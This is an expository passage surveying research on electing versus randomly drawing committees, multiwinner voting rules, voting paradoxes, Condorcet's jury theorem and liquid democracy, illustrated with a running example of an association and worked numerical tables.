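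An invented example shows how a follower can gain. Seven people face five questions, and three of them, A, B and C, form the committee. One voter outside the committee has the same opinions as B, and two have the same opinions as C. The seventh person, Dana, wants a no on every question.

| Member | Votes on the five questions | Weight if Dana is honest | Weight if Dana claims to agree with C |
|---|---|---|---|
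| A | 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Decisions | | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 |

A is closest to Dana, disagreeing with her only on the first question. But if A gets her vote, A and B together win that question, B and C win the next two, and Dana loses three times. If she pretends to share C's opinions, C decides everything and she loses only twice. (In this case her lie also gives the majority what it wants on every question, but nothing ensures that a lie will.)

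Cohensius and colleagues say that followers have no reason to misreport under majority voting. This is true for a single issue, or in a population so large that no one follower matters, but Dana's case shows it isn't true in general. Cohensius and colleagues expect that committee members may be able to gain by misreporting, since their stated positions determine who follows them.

Members can manipulate their weight especially easily if the association assigns followers before it knows the agenda, because it would have to use a questionnaire about other matters. A member could give the popular answer to every question, collect several hundred votes, and then use them as they please. Under Abramowitz and Mattei's system, representatives can announce their votes before the decision is final. This makes the manipulation less effective, because followers who are paying attention have time to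 move their weight elsewhere.

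## Does electing the committee work better than drawing lots?

If the aim is to minimise disagreements, electing the committee can improve only slightly on drawing lots. When every issue matters equally to everyone, no committee can beat direct voting, and a random committee of 25 already comes within about 8% of it on average, even in the worst case. Electing the members can gain at most that 8%, while a badly designed election can lose far more. The case for elections is stronger when voters care much more about some issues than others, or when they want to be able to remove members.

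### Judging a committee by its decisions

In *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, Skowron (2016) assumes, like Meir and colleagues, that voters care about a committee's decisions and not about who sits on it. In his opening example, six voters elect three of eight candidates. Each voter cares about a single issue and approves of the candidates who share their view on it. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 win.

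| Voter | Approves of candidates | Approved members on the committee | Gets their way by majority? | Chance if a random member decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 2 | Yes | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 2 | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 7 | 2 | Yes | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | No | 1/3 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 2 | Yes | 2/3 |
| Satisfied voters | | | 5 | 4 on average |

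No other committee does as well under either way of deciding. If a lottery filled the three seats from the same eight candidates, a majority vote would satisfy only about 3.2 voters on average. The election does better because, unlike a lottery, it uses the ballots, which show which issue each voter cares about and which candidates agree with them on it.

A committee sometimes satisfies more voters by letting a random member decide than by taking a majority vote. In another of Skowron's examples, most voters approve of only one or two candidates. The best committee satisfies two of the six voters if it decides by majority, but a committee that lets a random member decide can satisfy 2⅔ on average. A voter who approves of one member in three always loses a majority vote on their issue, but has a one-in-three chance of getting their way if a random member decides. Skowron therefore suggests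 that the ballots could determine how the committee decides as well as who sits on it.

The best way to elect a committee also depends on how it will decide:

| How the committee decides | Which committee to elect |
|---|---|
| By majority | The one where the most voters approve of more than half the members |
| A random member decides | The candidates with the most approvals |
| A change needs unanimity, and voters want to block changes | The one where the most voters approve of at least one member |
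| A change needs unanimity, and voters want changes to pass | The one where the most voters approve of every member |

Each row follows from asking when a voter gets the decision they want. If a random member decides, for example, a voter's chance of getting it is the share of members they approve of, so adding up these chances amounts to counting approvals. Skowron points out that the random-member case also describes a board whose members each handle some of the business alone, when nobody knows in advance who will handle what.

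The approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule elects the committee for which the most voters approve of at least one member. The general rule scores a committee by how much each voter likes their favorite member and ignores the other members. Proportional Approval Voting counts every member a voter approves of, but gives each additional one less weight. The first adds 1 point to the committee's score, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

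Skowron compared these rules in simulations with 500 voters and 500 candidates spread evenly along a line, where voters were more likely to support proposals closer to their own position. Simplified versions of the two rules and a rule that took the candidates with the highest total scores each elected 51 members. The three committees produced almost the same total satisfaction, but Chamberlin–Courant spread it most evenly, while the other two favored voters near the center. When Skowron left out issues on which a voter was nearly indifferent, Chamberlin–Courant also had a 4% higher total than the highest-score rule. It did better again on real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data.

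These results led Skowron to conjecture that the members' positions should be distributed like the voters'. A lottery among the voters achieves this on average without any ballots. His simulations did not include a lottery, so they show which elections work well but not whether any of them beats it.

A committee that mirrors the voters isn't always best, either. Skowron describes a population split equally into left-wing, centrist and right-wing camps, each of which cares about different issues. With one committee member from each camp, voters get their way on the issues they care about about 58% of the time. With three centrists, they do so 67% of the time, because the centrists always satisfy their own camp and each of the others half the time.

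### What a ranking of candidates leaves out

In the six-voter example, people know how the candidates will vote on the issue that matters to them. Jaworski and Skowron (2020), in *Evaluating Committees for Representative Democracies*, assume that nobody knows the agenda. Voters rank the candidates by how often they agree with them overall, and the election rule uses only these rankings. For committees of three or more, no such rule can limit how much worse the elected committee may be than the best one available.

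A simplified version of their proof needs only one voter, who wants a yes on ten issues. Five candidates stand for three seats. One agrees with the voter on everything, three agree only on the first five issues, and one agrees only on the last five. The best committee consists of the candidate who agrees on everything, one of the three, and the candidate who agrees on the last five, because it has a majority for yes on all ten issues.

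The voter ranks the perfect candidate first, but the other four are tied at five agreements each and may appear in any order. The rule has to give at least two seats to these four, and the ranking doesn't show which of them is different. In the worst case, the rule picks two who agree with the voter only on the first five issues. They outvote the remaining member on the last five, which causes five disagreements when the best committee would have had none. No finite ratio can therefore bound the rule's disagreements relative to the best committee's.

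Caragiannis and colleagues describe this as a result about deterministic rules, which always elect the same people from the same ballots. But a lottery among these five candidates would also do badly, since seven of the ten possible committees get five issues wrong. A lottery works well when it draws from the voters themselves, because its members then share the voters' opinions even on issues that were not on any ballot. Candidates may hold combinations of views that are rare in the population.

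The theorem also allows any pattern of opinions, but Jaworski and Skowron get better results for a society with two camps that disagree on every issue. They recommend a rule called $k$-Copeland, which compares candidates two at a time and elects those who win the most comparisons. Every candidate from the larger camp beats every candidate from the smaller one, so the larger camp wins a majority of seats if it has enough candidates, and the committee makes the best possible decisions. In an association split 600 to 400 on everything, $k$-Copeland would then avoid the 7.5% of extra disagreements that a random committee of 25 causes on average.

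Chamberlin–Courant can fail badly in the same kind of society. Suppose 999 members of the association belong to one camp and a single dissenter to the other, and each camp agrees on its favorite candidate. Once both favorites have seats, the rule allows any candidates to fill the other 23. Those seats could all go to candidates from the dissenter's camp, who would then decide every vote. The rule probably did better in Skowron's simulations because the voters there had many different favorites, so almost every seat mattered to some voter.

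Jaworski and Skowron also ran simulations with 500 voters, 100 candidates, 100 issues and 31 seats. $k$-Copeland produced the highest total satisfaction when society was strongly polarised into two camps or when opinions were completely random. With three or more groups, the single transferable vote (STV) did better. Under STV, a candidate who receives a certain number of first preferences wins a seat, and that many of the candidate's supporters are then set aside so that they don't fill further seats. This gives each sizable group roughly its share of the committee. STV was always better when the score put more weight on poorly served voters. The same rules did well when voters cared more about some issues than others.

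### Electing one person to decide everything

An election can go wrong even when voters know exactly what each candidate would do. *A Failure of Representative Democracy* (Baldiga, 2011) compares a majority vote on every pair of policies with electing one person to make all the choices. Each candidate commits to a complete ranking of the policies, and people vote for the candidate they expect to agree with most often. If the majorities' choices form a consistent ranking, the two methods agree when there are three policies but can differ when there are ten.

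In her example, people disagree about only five pairs of policies. The table below shows these as five yes-or-no issues, with numbers chosen to suit the association.

| Group | Members | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 | Issues lost under direct voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 490 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Minority 1 | 102 | Yes | No | No | No | No | 4 |
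| Minority 2 | 102 | No | Yes | No | No | No | 4 |
| Minority 3 | 102 | No | No | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Minority 4 | 102 | No | No | No | Yes | No | 4 |
| Minority 5 | 102 | No | No | No | No | Yes | 4 |

On each issue, a different minority sides with the mainstream, so direct voting produces five yeses, each by 592 votes to 408. Suppose a candidate who promises five yeses runs against one who promises five noes. Every minority agrees with the second candidate on four of the five issues, so the second candidate wins by 510 to 490 and overrules the majority on every issue.

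The social cost rises by 45%, from 2,040 to 2,960. A single voter drawn by lot would raise it by only 18% on average, and a random committee of 25 by about 8%.

A rival who promised one yes and four noes would beat the winner by 592 to 408. But the mainstream candidate still has no realistic chance of winning. Baldiga proves that the candidate with five noes beats everyone the mainstream candidate can beat, and many theories of elections rule out a candidate with such a rival.

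The result depends on giving one person all the power. If a proportional election filled 25 seats, the mainstream would get about 12 and each minority two or three. Each proposal would then get 14 or 15 votes and pass, as it does under direct voting.

The table is also a larger example of Anscombe's paradox, since a majority of voters (510 of 1,000) are on the losing side of most issues. Baharav and colleagues distinguish this from the milder Ostrogorski's paradox, in which the package of majority decisions loses a vote to some other package, not necessarily its exact opposite.

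In *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) apply the paradox to elections. The three questions in the earlier example with five voters become government posts, and two parties nominate candidates for each post. One party wins all three posts if people vote on each separately, but the other party wins if they have to choose one party for the whole government.

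Choosing a candidate is in effect voting on a bundle of issues. In *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, seven voters unanimously reject a bundle of nine proposals because each voter likes four and dislikes five, even though seven of the proposals each have majority support. According to the paper, such results may be rare when bundles form by chance, but someone who knows the voters' opinions and controls the bundles' contents can easily produce them. The danger in an election is therefore greater if a party or nominating committee decides which combinations of views voters can choose from.

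### The price of majority support

A candidate who needs majority support may have to go against the majority on some topics. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) measures how much the candidate must give up. In its example with nine voters and seven topics, each topic has a majority for yes.

| Voters | Opinions on the seven topics | Agreements with seven yeses | Agreements with no, no and five yeses |
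|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Y Y Y Y Y Y Y | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | Y Y Y N N N N | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | N N N Y Y N N | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | N N N N N Y Y | 2 | 4 |
| Total agreements | | 39 | 37 |
| Voters in favor | | 4 | 8 |

Seven yeses would lose by five votes to four, because five people disagree with most of the package. Changing the first two decisions to no reduces the total number of agreements by only two, because the majority on each of those topics was just five to four. The new package wins by eight to one. Changing only the last decision would also win a majority, and would follow the majority on six topics instead of five, but that package would have just five supporters and 36 agreements.

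Fritsch and Wattenhofer prove that with $t$ topics, there is always a package with majority support that follows the majority on at least

$$\left\lceil\frac{t+1}{2}\right\rceil$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is four topics out of seven, or 21 out of forty. They also prove that no higher number is possible in general. Baldiga's population illustrates this for five topics, where the formula gives three. All 510 minority voters oppose any package with four or five yeses, but 796 members support one with three.

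Most of this guarantee is easy to prove. If a majority opposes a package, a majority supports its exact opposite. So with seven topics, if a package that follows the majority on four lacks enough support, its opposite, which follows the majority on three, has it. Getting from three to four is harder. The proof adds up the supporters of all packages that follow the majority on more than half the topics, giving more weight to packages that follow it on more topics. If none of these packages had majority support, the total would be too small to be consistent with a majority for yes on every topic.

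When the number of topics is even, some voters may agree with exactly half of a package. Fritsch and Wattenhofer count them as supporters, which makes a majority easier to reach. If these voters abstain instead, a package could pass this test and still lose the vote, for example if all but three people abstain and those three split two to one against it. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that some package with the same number of majority decisions always has more supporters than opponents, unless the voters are evenly split on every topic. They also give an efficient method for finding such a package, but show that deciding whether a package can follow even one more majority is computationally hard in general.

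Counting the topics decided against the majority can overstate the loss from requiring majority support, because going against a slim majority does little harm. Fritsch and Wattenhofer therefore also compare the total number of agreements between voters and decisions. With three topics, the best package that a majority supports always keeps at least five sixths of the agreements that direct voting would achieve. With very many topics, it can keep only about 79% in some populations. A random committee avoids this loss because its decisions never have to win a vote as a package.

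### A few candidates whom no outsider can beat

Sometimes every candidate would lose to some rival in a two-way vote. But it is always possible to choose a group of six or fewer candidates so that no majority of voters prefers the same outsider to every member, however many voters and candidates there are. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues prove this in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024).

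Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A few good choices*, have since lowered the number to five. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short proof that relies on a specially designed lottery over candidates. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, they can design it so that no candidate does too well against it: at most a share $1-t$ of voters would prefer any given candidate to a random draw with a probability above $t$. Some group of five candidates from this lottery then ranks high enough with all but a share $t^5$ of voters. An outsider can win over only the voters in these two shares, so at most

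$$1-t+t^5$$

of the electorate prefers the outsider to all five. With $t\approx0.67$ this is 46.5%, which is less than half.

Two candidates are not always enough, and it is still unknown whether three always are. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* poses the problem of finding an election that needs at least four. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) proves that four are enough if voters and candidates are points on a flat map and voters prefer whoever is closer.

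The theorem concerns people's preferences between candidates, not what the candidates would decide together. Suppose 600 members of the association want the journal and share a favorite candidate. A committee of that candidate and four opponents of the journal passes the test, because at most 400 people could prefer an outsider to all five. Yet the committee rejects the journal by four votes to one. As with Chamberlin–Courant, having their favorite on the committee is little help to voters if the other members always outvote that person. The theorem is more useful for shortlisting candidates or workshop venues when the voters make the final choice.

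### Accountability, competence and known positions

Elected members who want another term have a reason to keep their promises, while members drawn by lot will leave at the end of their term whatever they do. None of these models measure this advantage of elections. They fix each candidate's opinions in advance, so the threat of losing the next election can't change anything.

A system that makes members more accountable can also make the committee less representative. In *Modeling Representation of Minorities Under Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Laslier and colleagues (2018) point out that single-member districts give every voter an identifiable representative but serve minorities poorly when those minorities are spread across all districts. Party lists can represent such groups well but make it harder to hold any one member responsible.

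Faliszewski and colleagues also simulated elections for 34 seats in a population with two camps of 40% each and a centrist group of 20%. The candidates were spread evenly across the range of political views. STV gave the centrists about a fifth of the seats. A rule that let each voter support as many candidates as there were seats gave them none, and a rule that added up points from the rankings gave them nearly all. The results were much more proportional when the candidates' views were distributed like the voters'. An association that relies on volunteers can't assume they will be, since people with unusual views may be more eager to stand.

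Voters can also try to elect competent people, which matters most for questions with a correct answer. On a question of preference, a competent member who disagrees with most of the association still adds to the social cost.

Jaworski and Skowron assume that voters know where candidates stand, since politicians talk about their positions during campaigns. Knowing this helps with issues already on the agenda. If the association is about to decide on the journal and everyone knows which candidates support it, an election can work almost like a referendum. But a campaign in 2019 would not have revealed who wanted to move the workshop online during a pandemic. Voters then have to hope that candidates who agree with them about journals and fees will also agree with them about this, whereas a random committee will probably be divided much as the association is.

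## What if some voters know more than others?

When the aim is to match voters' preferences, no method does better than a vote by everyone. When a question has a correct answer, a well-chosen committee can be right more often than the whole population, but this is harder than it sounds. Large numbers of barely informed people do very well as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. And in experiments, people who can delegate their votes to experts do so too often.

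Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether the association's printer is about to go bankrupt. A member's competence is their chance of answering such a question correctly, and we judge a voting procedure by its chance of reaching the correct decision instead of by its social cost.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, as described earlier, applies to voters who err independently and are each right with the same probability $p$ above one half. The majority of such voters is more likely to be right when the group is larger.

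When $p=0.6$, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven voters, at least six must be right, and the chance of this is

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,11-j}\approx75.3\%.$$

When $p$ is above one half, larger groups do better because adding two people to an odd-sized group corrects more decisions than it spoils. The newcomers can change the result only if the others are one vote apart. With $q=1-p$, a one-vote majority for the wrong answer is $q/p$ times as likely as one for the right answer. But the newcomers are $p^2/q^2$ times as likely to both be right as to both be wrong. They therefore correct $p/q$ times as many decisions as they spoil, or three for every two when $p=0.6$. If $p$ is below one half, this ratio is below 1, and each added pair makes the group less likely to be right.

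Independence matters just as much. Suppose most members judge the printer by the same newspaper report. The report is accurate three times out of four, and each reader is then right 70% of the time. When it is misleading, each reader is right 30% of the time. Each reader is therefore right 60% of the time overall, but no group of readers, however large, can be right more than 75% of the time, because a misleading report leads most of them to the wrong answer at once.

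| Voters | Each right 60%, independently | Each right 60%, all reading the same report | Each right 40%, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 2% |

Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, cite a result by Pivato that a large group can still approach certainty of choosing correctly when its members' votes are correlated, provided the average covariance between votes becomes small enough. This condition would hold if voters shared mistakes only within many small circles of friends, but not if the whole electorate read one misleading report.

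Voters also don't need to be equally competent. In a large population with independent votes, the majority is almost certainly right if average competence is clearly above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is clearly below.

### A few experts or many ordinary voters?

A majority vote of 11 ordinary voters who are each right 60% of the time is about as reliable as one expert who is right 75% of the time. Three such experts voting together are right 84% of the time, about as often as 25 ordinary voters. But 101 ordinary voters are right 98% of the time. A larger group can make up for its members' lack of knowledge, unless they are right less than half the time on average.

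Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018), in *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, consider voters whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 99%. The average is 49.5%, so a large electorate will almost certainly get the answer wrong. If each household of five instead sends its most competent member to vote, these representatives are right 82.5% of the time on average, and a large number of them will almost certainly get it right.

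Larger groups can find better representatives, but there will be fewer of them. If $n$ voters form groups of $K$, and the chosen representatives are right with probability $\mu$, the majority's chance of error is roughly

$$\big(4\mu(1-\mu)\big)^{n/(2K)},$$

leaving out a factor that changes slowly. A larger $K$ makes the term in brackets smaller, which helps, but it also makes the exponent smaller, which hurts. Once representatives are good, there is little left to gain from making them better, while every doubling of $K$ halves the exponent. Magdon-Ismail and Xia prove that if the cost of voting doesn't depend on the number of representatives, the best group size never exceeds some constant, however large the population. The best number of representatives is therefore proportional to the population. If competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and groups always choose their best member, the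 formula gives a best group size of six.

Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, remove the groups and form the committee from the $k$ most competent people in the whole population. The best $k$ is again proportional to the population, even though a much smaller committee could be made up entirely of near-perfect experts. When competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best $k$ is between 17% and 50% of the population, and their simulations suggest about a quarter.

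The argument about adding two people explains why. Suppose a committee consists of the best voters, who are each right 90% of the time. A one-vote majority for the right answer is then at most nine times as likely as one for the wrong answer. Two newcomers who are each right 75% of the time are exactly nine times as likely to both be right as to both be wrong ($0.75^2$ against $0.25^2$). Two people more competent than that would therefore correct more decisions than they spoil, so they belong on the committee even if they are less competent than its existing members. If competence is spread evenly between 10% and 90%, almost 19% of the population already qualifies.

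These theorems give the committee size with the highest chance of being right, which can be much larger than the smallest size that is good enough. In the association, with competence spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 25 best members would each be right at least 97.5% of the time, and their majority would be wrong less than once in a trillion decisions. Adding another two hundred members would lower the error rate further, but by too little to notice.

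When experts are only slightly better than chance, the size of the committee matters. Magdon-Ismail and Xia give the example of 235 million American voters whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 45% and 52%. A direct vote would almost certainly give the wrong answer. A House of Representatives with 435 members, each the most competent person in their district, would be right about 80% of the time. Doubling its size would raise this to 88%, and a House twenty times as large would be almost certain to be right. The example is generous in assuming that elections pick the most competent person. People in a household may know which of them is best informed, but voters in a district of 540,000 probably don't.

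### Why the best size is so different from before

The best number of representatives is much smaller when each additional one adds a cost. Magdon-Ismail and Xia assume that the benefit of a correct decision grows as some power of the population, and the cost of voting as some power of the number of representatives. The best number then grows at most logarithmically with the population, rather than in proportion to it. If larger populations can find representatives who are ever closer to certain to be right, a constant number is enough.

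The table shows the effect when each representative is right 60% of the time. A correct decision is worth one unit to every voter, and each representative's vote costs one unit. The last column repeats the earlier worst-case calculation for matching preferences, where a vote again costs as much as one disagreement.

| Voters | Best number for a question of fact | Best number for matching preferences |
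|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75 | 19 |
| 1 million | about 370 | about 1,900 |
| 1 billion | about 700 | about 190,000 |

In a small population, a question of fact requires a larger committee than a question of preference, because every voter loses a full unit when the committee gets a fact wrong, while the total loss from a mistake about preferences is only the difference in size between the two camps. In a large population, the question of preference requires the larger committee. The calculation for preferences is based on the worst split of opinion, which moves closer to 50–50 as the committee grows, so there is always an issue close enough to cause errors. On a question of fact, competence of 60% stays at 60% however large the population is. Each extra representative therefore cuts the chance of error by about the same proportion, and a few hundred are enough for almost any population.

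The logarithm therefore depends on representatives being right more than half the time by a fixed margin. If they were right only 51% of the time, the committee would need about a hundred times as many members to be equally reliable.

Real parliaments are much smaller than would be best if votes cost nothing. Revel and colleagues fitted a curve to 240 legislatures and found that their size grows roughly as the population to the power 0.36, close to the cube root mentioned earlier. A power of 0.36 would mean about 145 members for a million people.

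A committee of 145 experts can still beat a vote by all million people if the population's average competence is at or below one half and the experts' is above it. If the population's average is clearly above one half, both are almost certain to be right. For averages only slightly above one half, Revel and colleagues prove that the committee wins only if the excess is at most roughly $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ times a constant that depends on how competence is distributed. If the experts are each right about 60% of the time, a majority of the 145 is right 99.3% of the time. A million independent voters do better than that once their average competence exceeds about 50.12%.

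This looks like a very strong case for referendums, but it assumes that a million people make their mistakes independently. If a single misleading report can fool most of the electorate, a direct vote can't be nearly certain to reach the right answer, and a committee of 145 people who have read the printer's accounts might do much better.

Expertise in one subject may also come with ignorance of another. Magdon-Ismail and Xia describe a population in which half the voters are right two thirds of the time on one issue and one third of the time on a second, and the other half have the opposite strengths. Any committee drawn from these voters has an average competence of at most one half on at least one of the issues, so no selection method can make it reliable on both. The association would have to send finance questions to the members who understand finance and legal questions to the lawyers.

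### Passing votes along

Liquid democracy tries to do this without anyone appointing the experts. On each issue, every member may vote or pass their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. If Ana gives her vote to Ben and Ben gives both votes to Carla, Carla votes with a weight of three. The members who keep their votes form the committee.

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) traces liquid democracy to Charles Dodgson in 1884 and James Miller in 1969. The German Pirate Party adopted an online platform for it in 2010, and DAOs that control billions of dollars now use it. According to *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Hall and Miyazaki studied its use in 18 DAOs, covering 1,700 proposals and 250,000 votes.

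Passing votes along creates some procedural problems. If Carla gives her votes back to Ana, all three votes go round in a circle and nobody casts them. Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, also examine linked questions. A member of the court in the earlier example could delegate the obligation, the breach and the verdict to three different people, and end up casting votes that contradict each other.

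The more serious worry is that a few people will collect too many votes. In the Pirate Party, a linguistics professor in Bamberg received so many that, in the words of *Der Spiegel*, his "vote was like a decree".

### How delegating to experts can do harm

Suppose one member of the association is well known for her financial judgement and is right about the printer 80% of the time. The other 999 are right 60% of the time. They all know her, and none of them knows anyone else who is better informed. If everybody votes, the majority is almost certain to be right. If the others all pass their votes to her, the decision is right only 80% of the time, even though each of them chose a more competent person.

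This can happen even if she doesn't hold every vote. If she holds 100 votes, the association is still right more than 99.9% of the time, because the other 900 usually outvote her when she is wrong. If she holds 200, accuracy drops to about 81%. The threshold is around 167 votes, one sixth of the total, where the others' expected lead just cancels her block.

In 2018, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia turned this into a general impossibility result, which *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) summarises. The result covers rules under which people delegate only to someone more competent and decide based only on the people they know. Any such rule that beats direct voting in some cases also does substantial harm in some large populations. Roughly, this is because a rule can help only if people sometimes delegate, and a voter who knows one better-informed person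 can't tell whether hundreds of others are about to choose the same one.

A central authority could prevent the harm by limiting how many votes anyone may collect. Kahng and his co-authors prove that this works if the limit grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of voters. This limit is strict, since $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is only 3.7 for a million voters.

In *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (2019), Caragiannis and Micha went further and found cases where delegation does much worse than both a direct vote and a single expert. For example, suppose 998 members are right 55% of the time and know only one better-informed person, who is right 60% of the time. The last member is an expert who is right 99% of the time, but nobody knows her. If the 998 delegate to the person they know, the decision is right 60% of the time, while a direct vote would be right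 more than 99.9% of the time. Caragiannis and Micha also show that finding even a nearly optimal pattern of delegation is computationally hard in general, so an organiser who knew everyone's competence might still be unable to arrange the votes well.

*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) replies that this critique of liquid democracy has little relevance to the real world. That depends mainly on how often real voters all delegate to the same person.

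### When delegation is safe

Halpern and colleagues argue that it usually won't. In their model there is no fixed network, and anyone may delegate to anyone, with probabilities that depend on competence. They prove that delegation does no substantial harm in a large population if two conditions hold:

- The largest number of votes held by one person grows more slowly than the population.
- Delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by at least some fixed amount.

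If delegation also raises average competence from clearly below one half to clearly above it, the decision goes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right.

The proof compares the expected lead with the size of random fluctuations. If nobody holds more than $C$ of the $n$ votes, the number of correct votes has a standard deviation of at most about $\tfrac12\sqrt{nC}$. With a million voters and no one holding more than a thousand votes, this is about 15,800. If the average competence behind a vote is 60%, the expected number of correct votes is 600,000, which is over six standard deviations above the 500,000 needed. A limit of a thousand votes per person is far weaker than a limit of three or four.

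Halpern and colleagues show that three patterns of behavior meet both conditions. In the first, everybody delegates with the same probability $d$, to a random person more competent than themselves. In the second, less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose someone at random. In the third, everybody is equally likely to delegate and slightly favors competent people. In the second and third patterns, the largest number of votes any one person holds grows only logarithmically with the population.

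Delegating only to more competent people concentrates votes much more, because anyone who delegates also passes on the votes they have received. A formula from the proof implies that the most competent person ends up with about $n^d/\Gamma(1+d)$ votes on average, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and the denominator is close to 1.

| Chance that a member delegates | Average votes held by the best member, out of 1,000 | Out of 1 million |
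|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 520 | 261,000 |

Both rows satisfy the theorem, since the best member's share of the votes shrinks as the population grows. But when 90% delegate, it shrinks so slowly that that member still holds a quarter of the votes in a population of a million. The theorem is reassuring for large populations with moderate delegation, but much less so for an association where most members delegate.

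The model also assumes that nobody has the kind of fame that creates a star. If a celebrity attracts 20% of all delegated votes no matter how large the population is, the first condition fails. The case of the professor in Bamberg suggests that this can happen.

### When experts are wrong together

Both sides of this exchange assume that voters err independently. Gilbert and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, people can delegate before some public information appears, such as an audit or a false rumor, and this information then affects their competence in different ways.

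Suppose a consultant will publish a report on the printer after members have delegated, and the report is equally likely to be sound or misleading. A hundred members with financial training will rely on it, so each is right 95% of the time if it is sound and 35% if it is misleading, or 65% on average. The other 900 will ignore it, and each is right 60% of the time either way. A direct vote is almost certain to be right in both cases. If the 900 delegate to the hundred because of their higher average, the association gets the answer wrong whenever the report is misleading, which is half the time. Spreading the votes evenly over the hundred experts doesn't help, because they all rely on the same report.

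With the numbers reversed, delegating to people who are less competent on average can be right. If 900 members rely on the report and 100 ignore it, a direct vote gives the wrong result whenever the report misleads. Delegating all votes to the 100 who ignore it lowers average competence from 65% to 60%, but raises the chance of a correct decision from about 50% to about 98%.

Gilbert and colleagues therefore propose that people delegate only to someone who would be clearly more competent whatever the information turns out to be. This rule extends earlier guarantees to their setting, but it may leave too few acceptable delegates. A looser version accepts someone who is clearly better in one case and not much worse in the other, but it needs extra conditions on how votes spread out. Both versions require reliable labels showing voters who is better in which circumstances, and Gilbert and colleagues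 leave open where these would come from.

### What people do when they can delegate

Mooers and colleagues prove that some delegation can always help a group of limited size. In their model, everyone wants the correct answer and the experts are publicly known. The other voters' information ranges from pure guesswork to as good as an expert's, and each of them privately knows how reliable their own is. There is always an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that nobody has a reason to leave) in which some people delegate and the group is right more often than if everyone voted.

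The gains from delegating to better-informed voters are small and depend on most voters still voting for themselves. Suppose a group of five has one expert who is right 70% of the time and four other members who are each right between 50% and 70% of the time. Only members who are right less than about 54% of the time, or about one in five of the non-experts, should delegate to the expert. This raises the group's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.1%. If all four delegate, the expert decides alone and accuracy falls to 70%.

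The researchers tested this with 300 participants, who voted online in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. Each round, the computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and sent everyone a hint, along with the probability that the hint was correct. In some rounds non-experts could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain. Non-experts delegated two to three and a half times as often as the theory recommends, but abstained about as often as it recommends.

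Delegation and majority voting by everyone gave the same result in more than 70% of rounds, and the overall differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled their data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and looked only at decisions where the two methods disagreed. Majority voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and in 67% of those with groups of fifteen. In the most likely result for groups of five, majority voting was right in 54% of the disagreements and delegation in 46%. Since the methods disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, this makes delegation about two percentage points less accurate overall.

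A participant who sees that her hint is 55% reliable and an expert's is 70% naturally compares the two numbers and overlooks what the group loses when many others also delegate. Delegating would be right if she and the expert were the only two people deciding. To check whether showing the percentages caused this mistake, Mooers and colleagues ran another experiment without them. They showed 550 people 300 moving dots for one second and asked whether a small share of the dots was drifting left or right. The experts were the 20% of each group with the best recent scores, and they were only slightly more accurate than the rest, at 63% against 58% in the easier version.

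People again delegated far more often than they abstained, and more than twice as often in groups of five. Majority voting beat delegation in 87% of the simulated experiments with groups of five, 97% with groups of fifteen and 95% with a group of 125. Accuracy under all the methods rose from about 65% in the smallest groups to at least 90% in the largest, so having more voters improved accuracy far more than the choice of method did.

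Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, report more encouraging results. They asked groups of people who knew each other to answer general knowledge questions, and let each person choose a delegate from the group. Votes tended to go to more competent people without concentrating on a few of them, as the theory by Halpern and colleagues requires. But as Mooers and colleagues point out, there were few data points, and delegation did not produce significantly more correct answers than majority voting.

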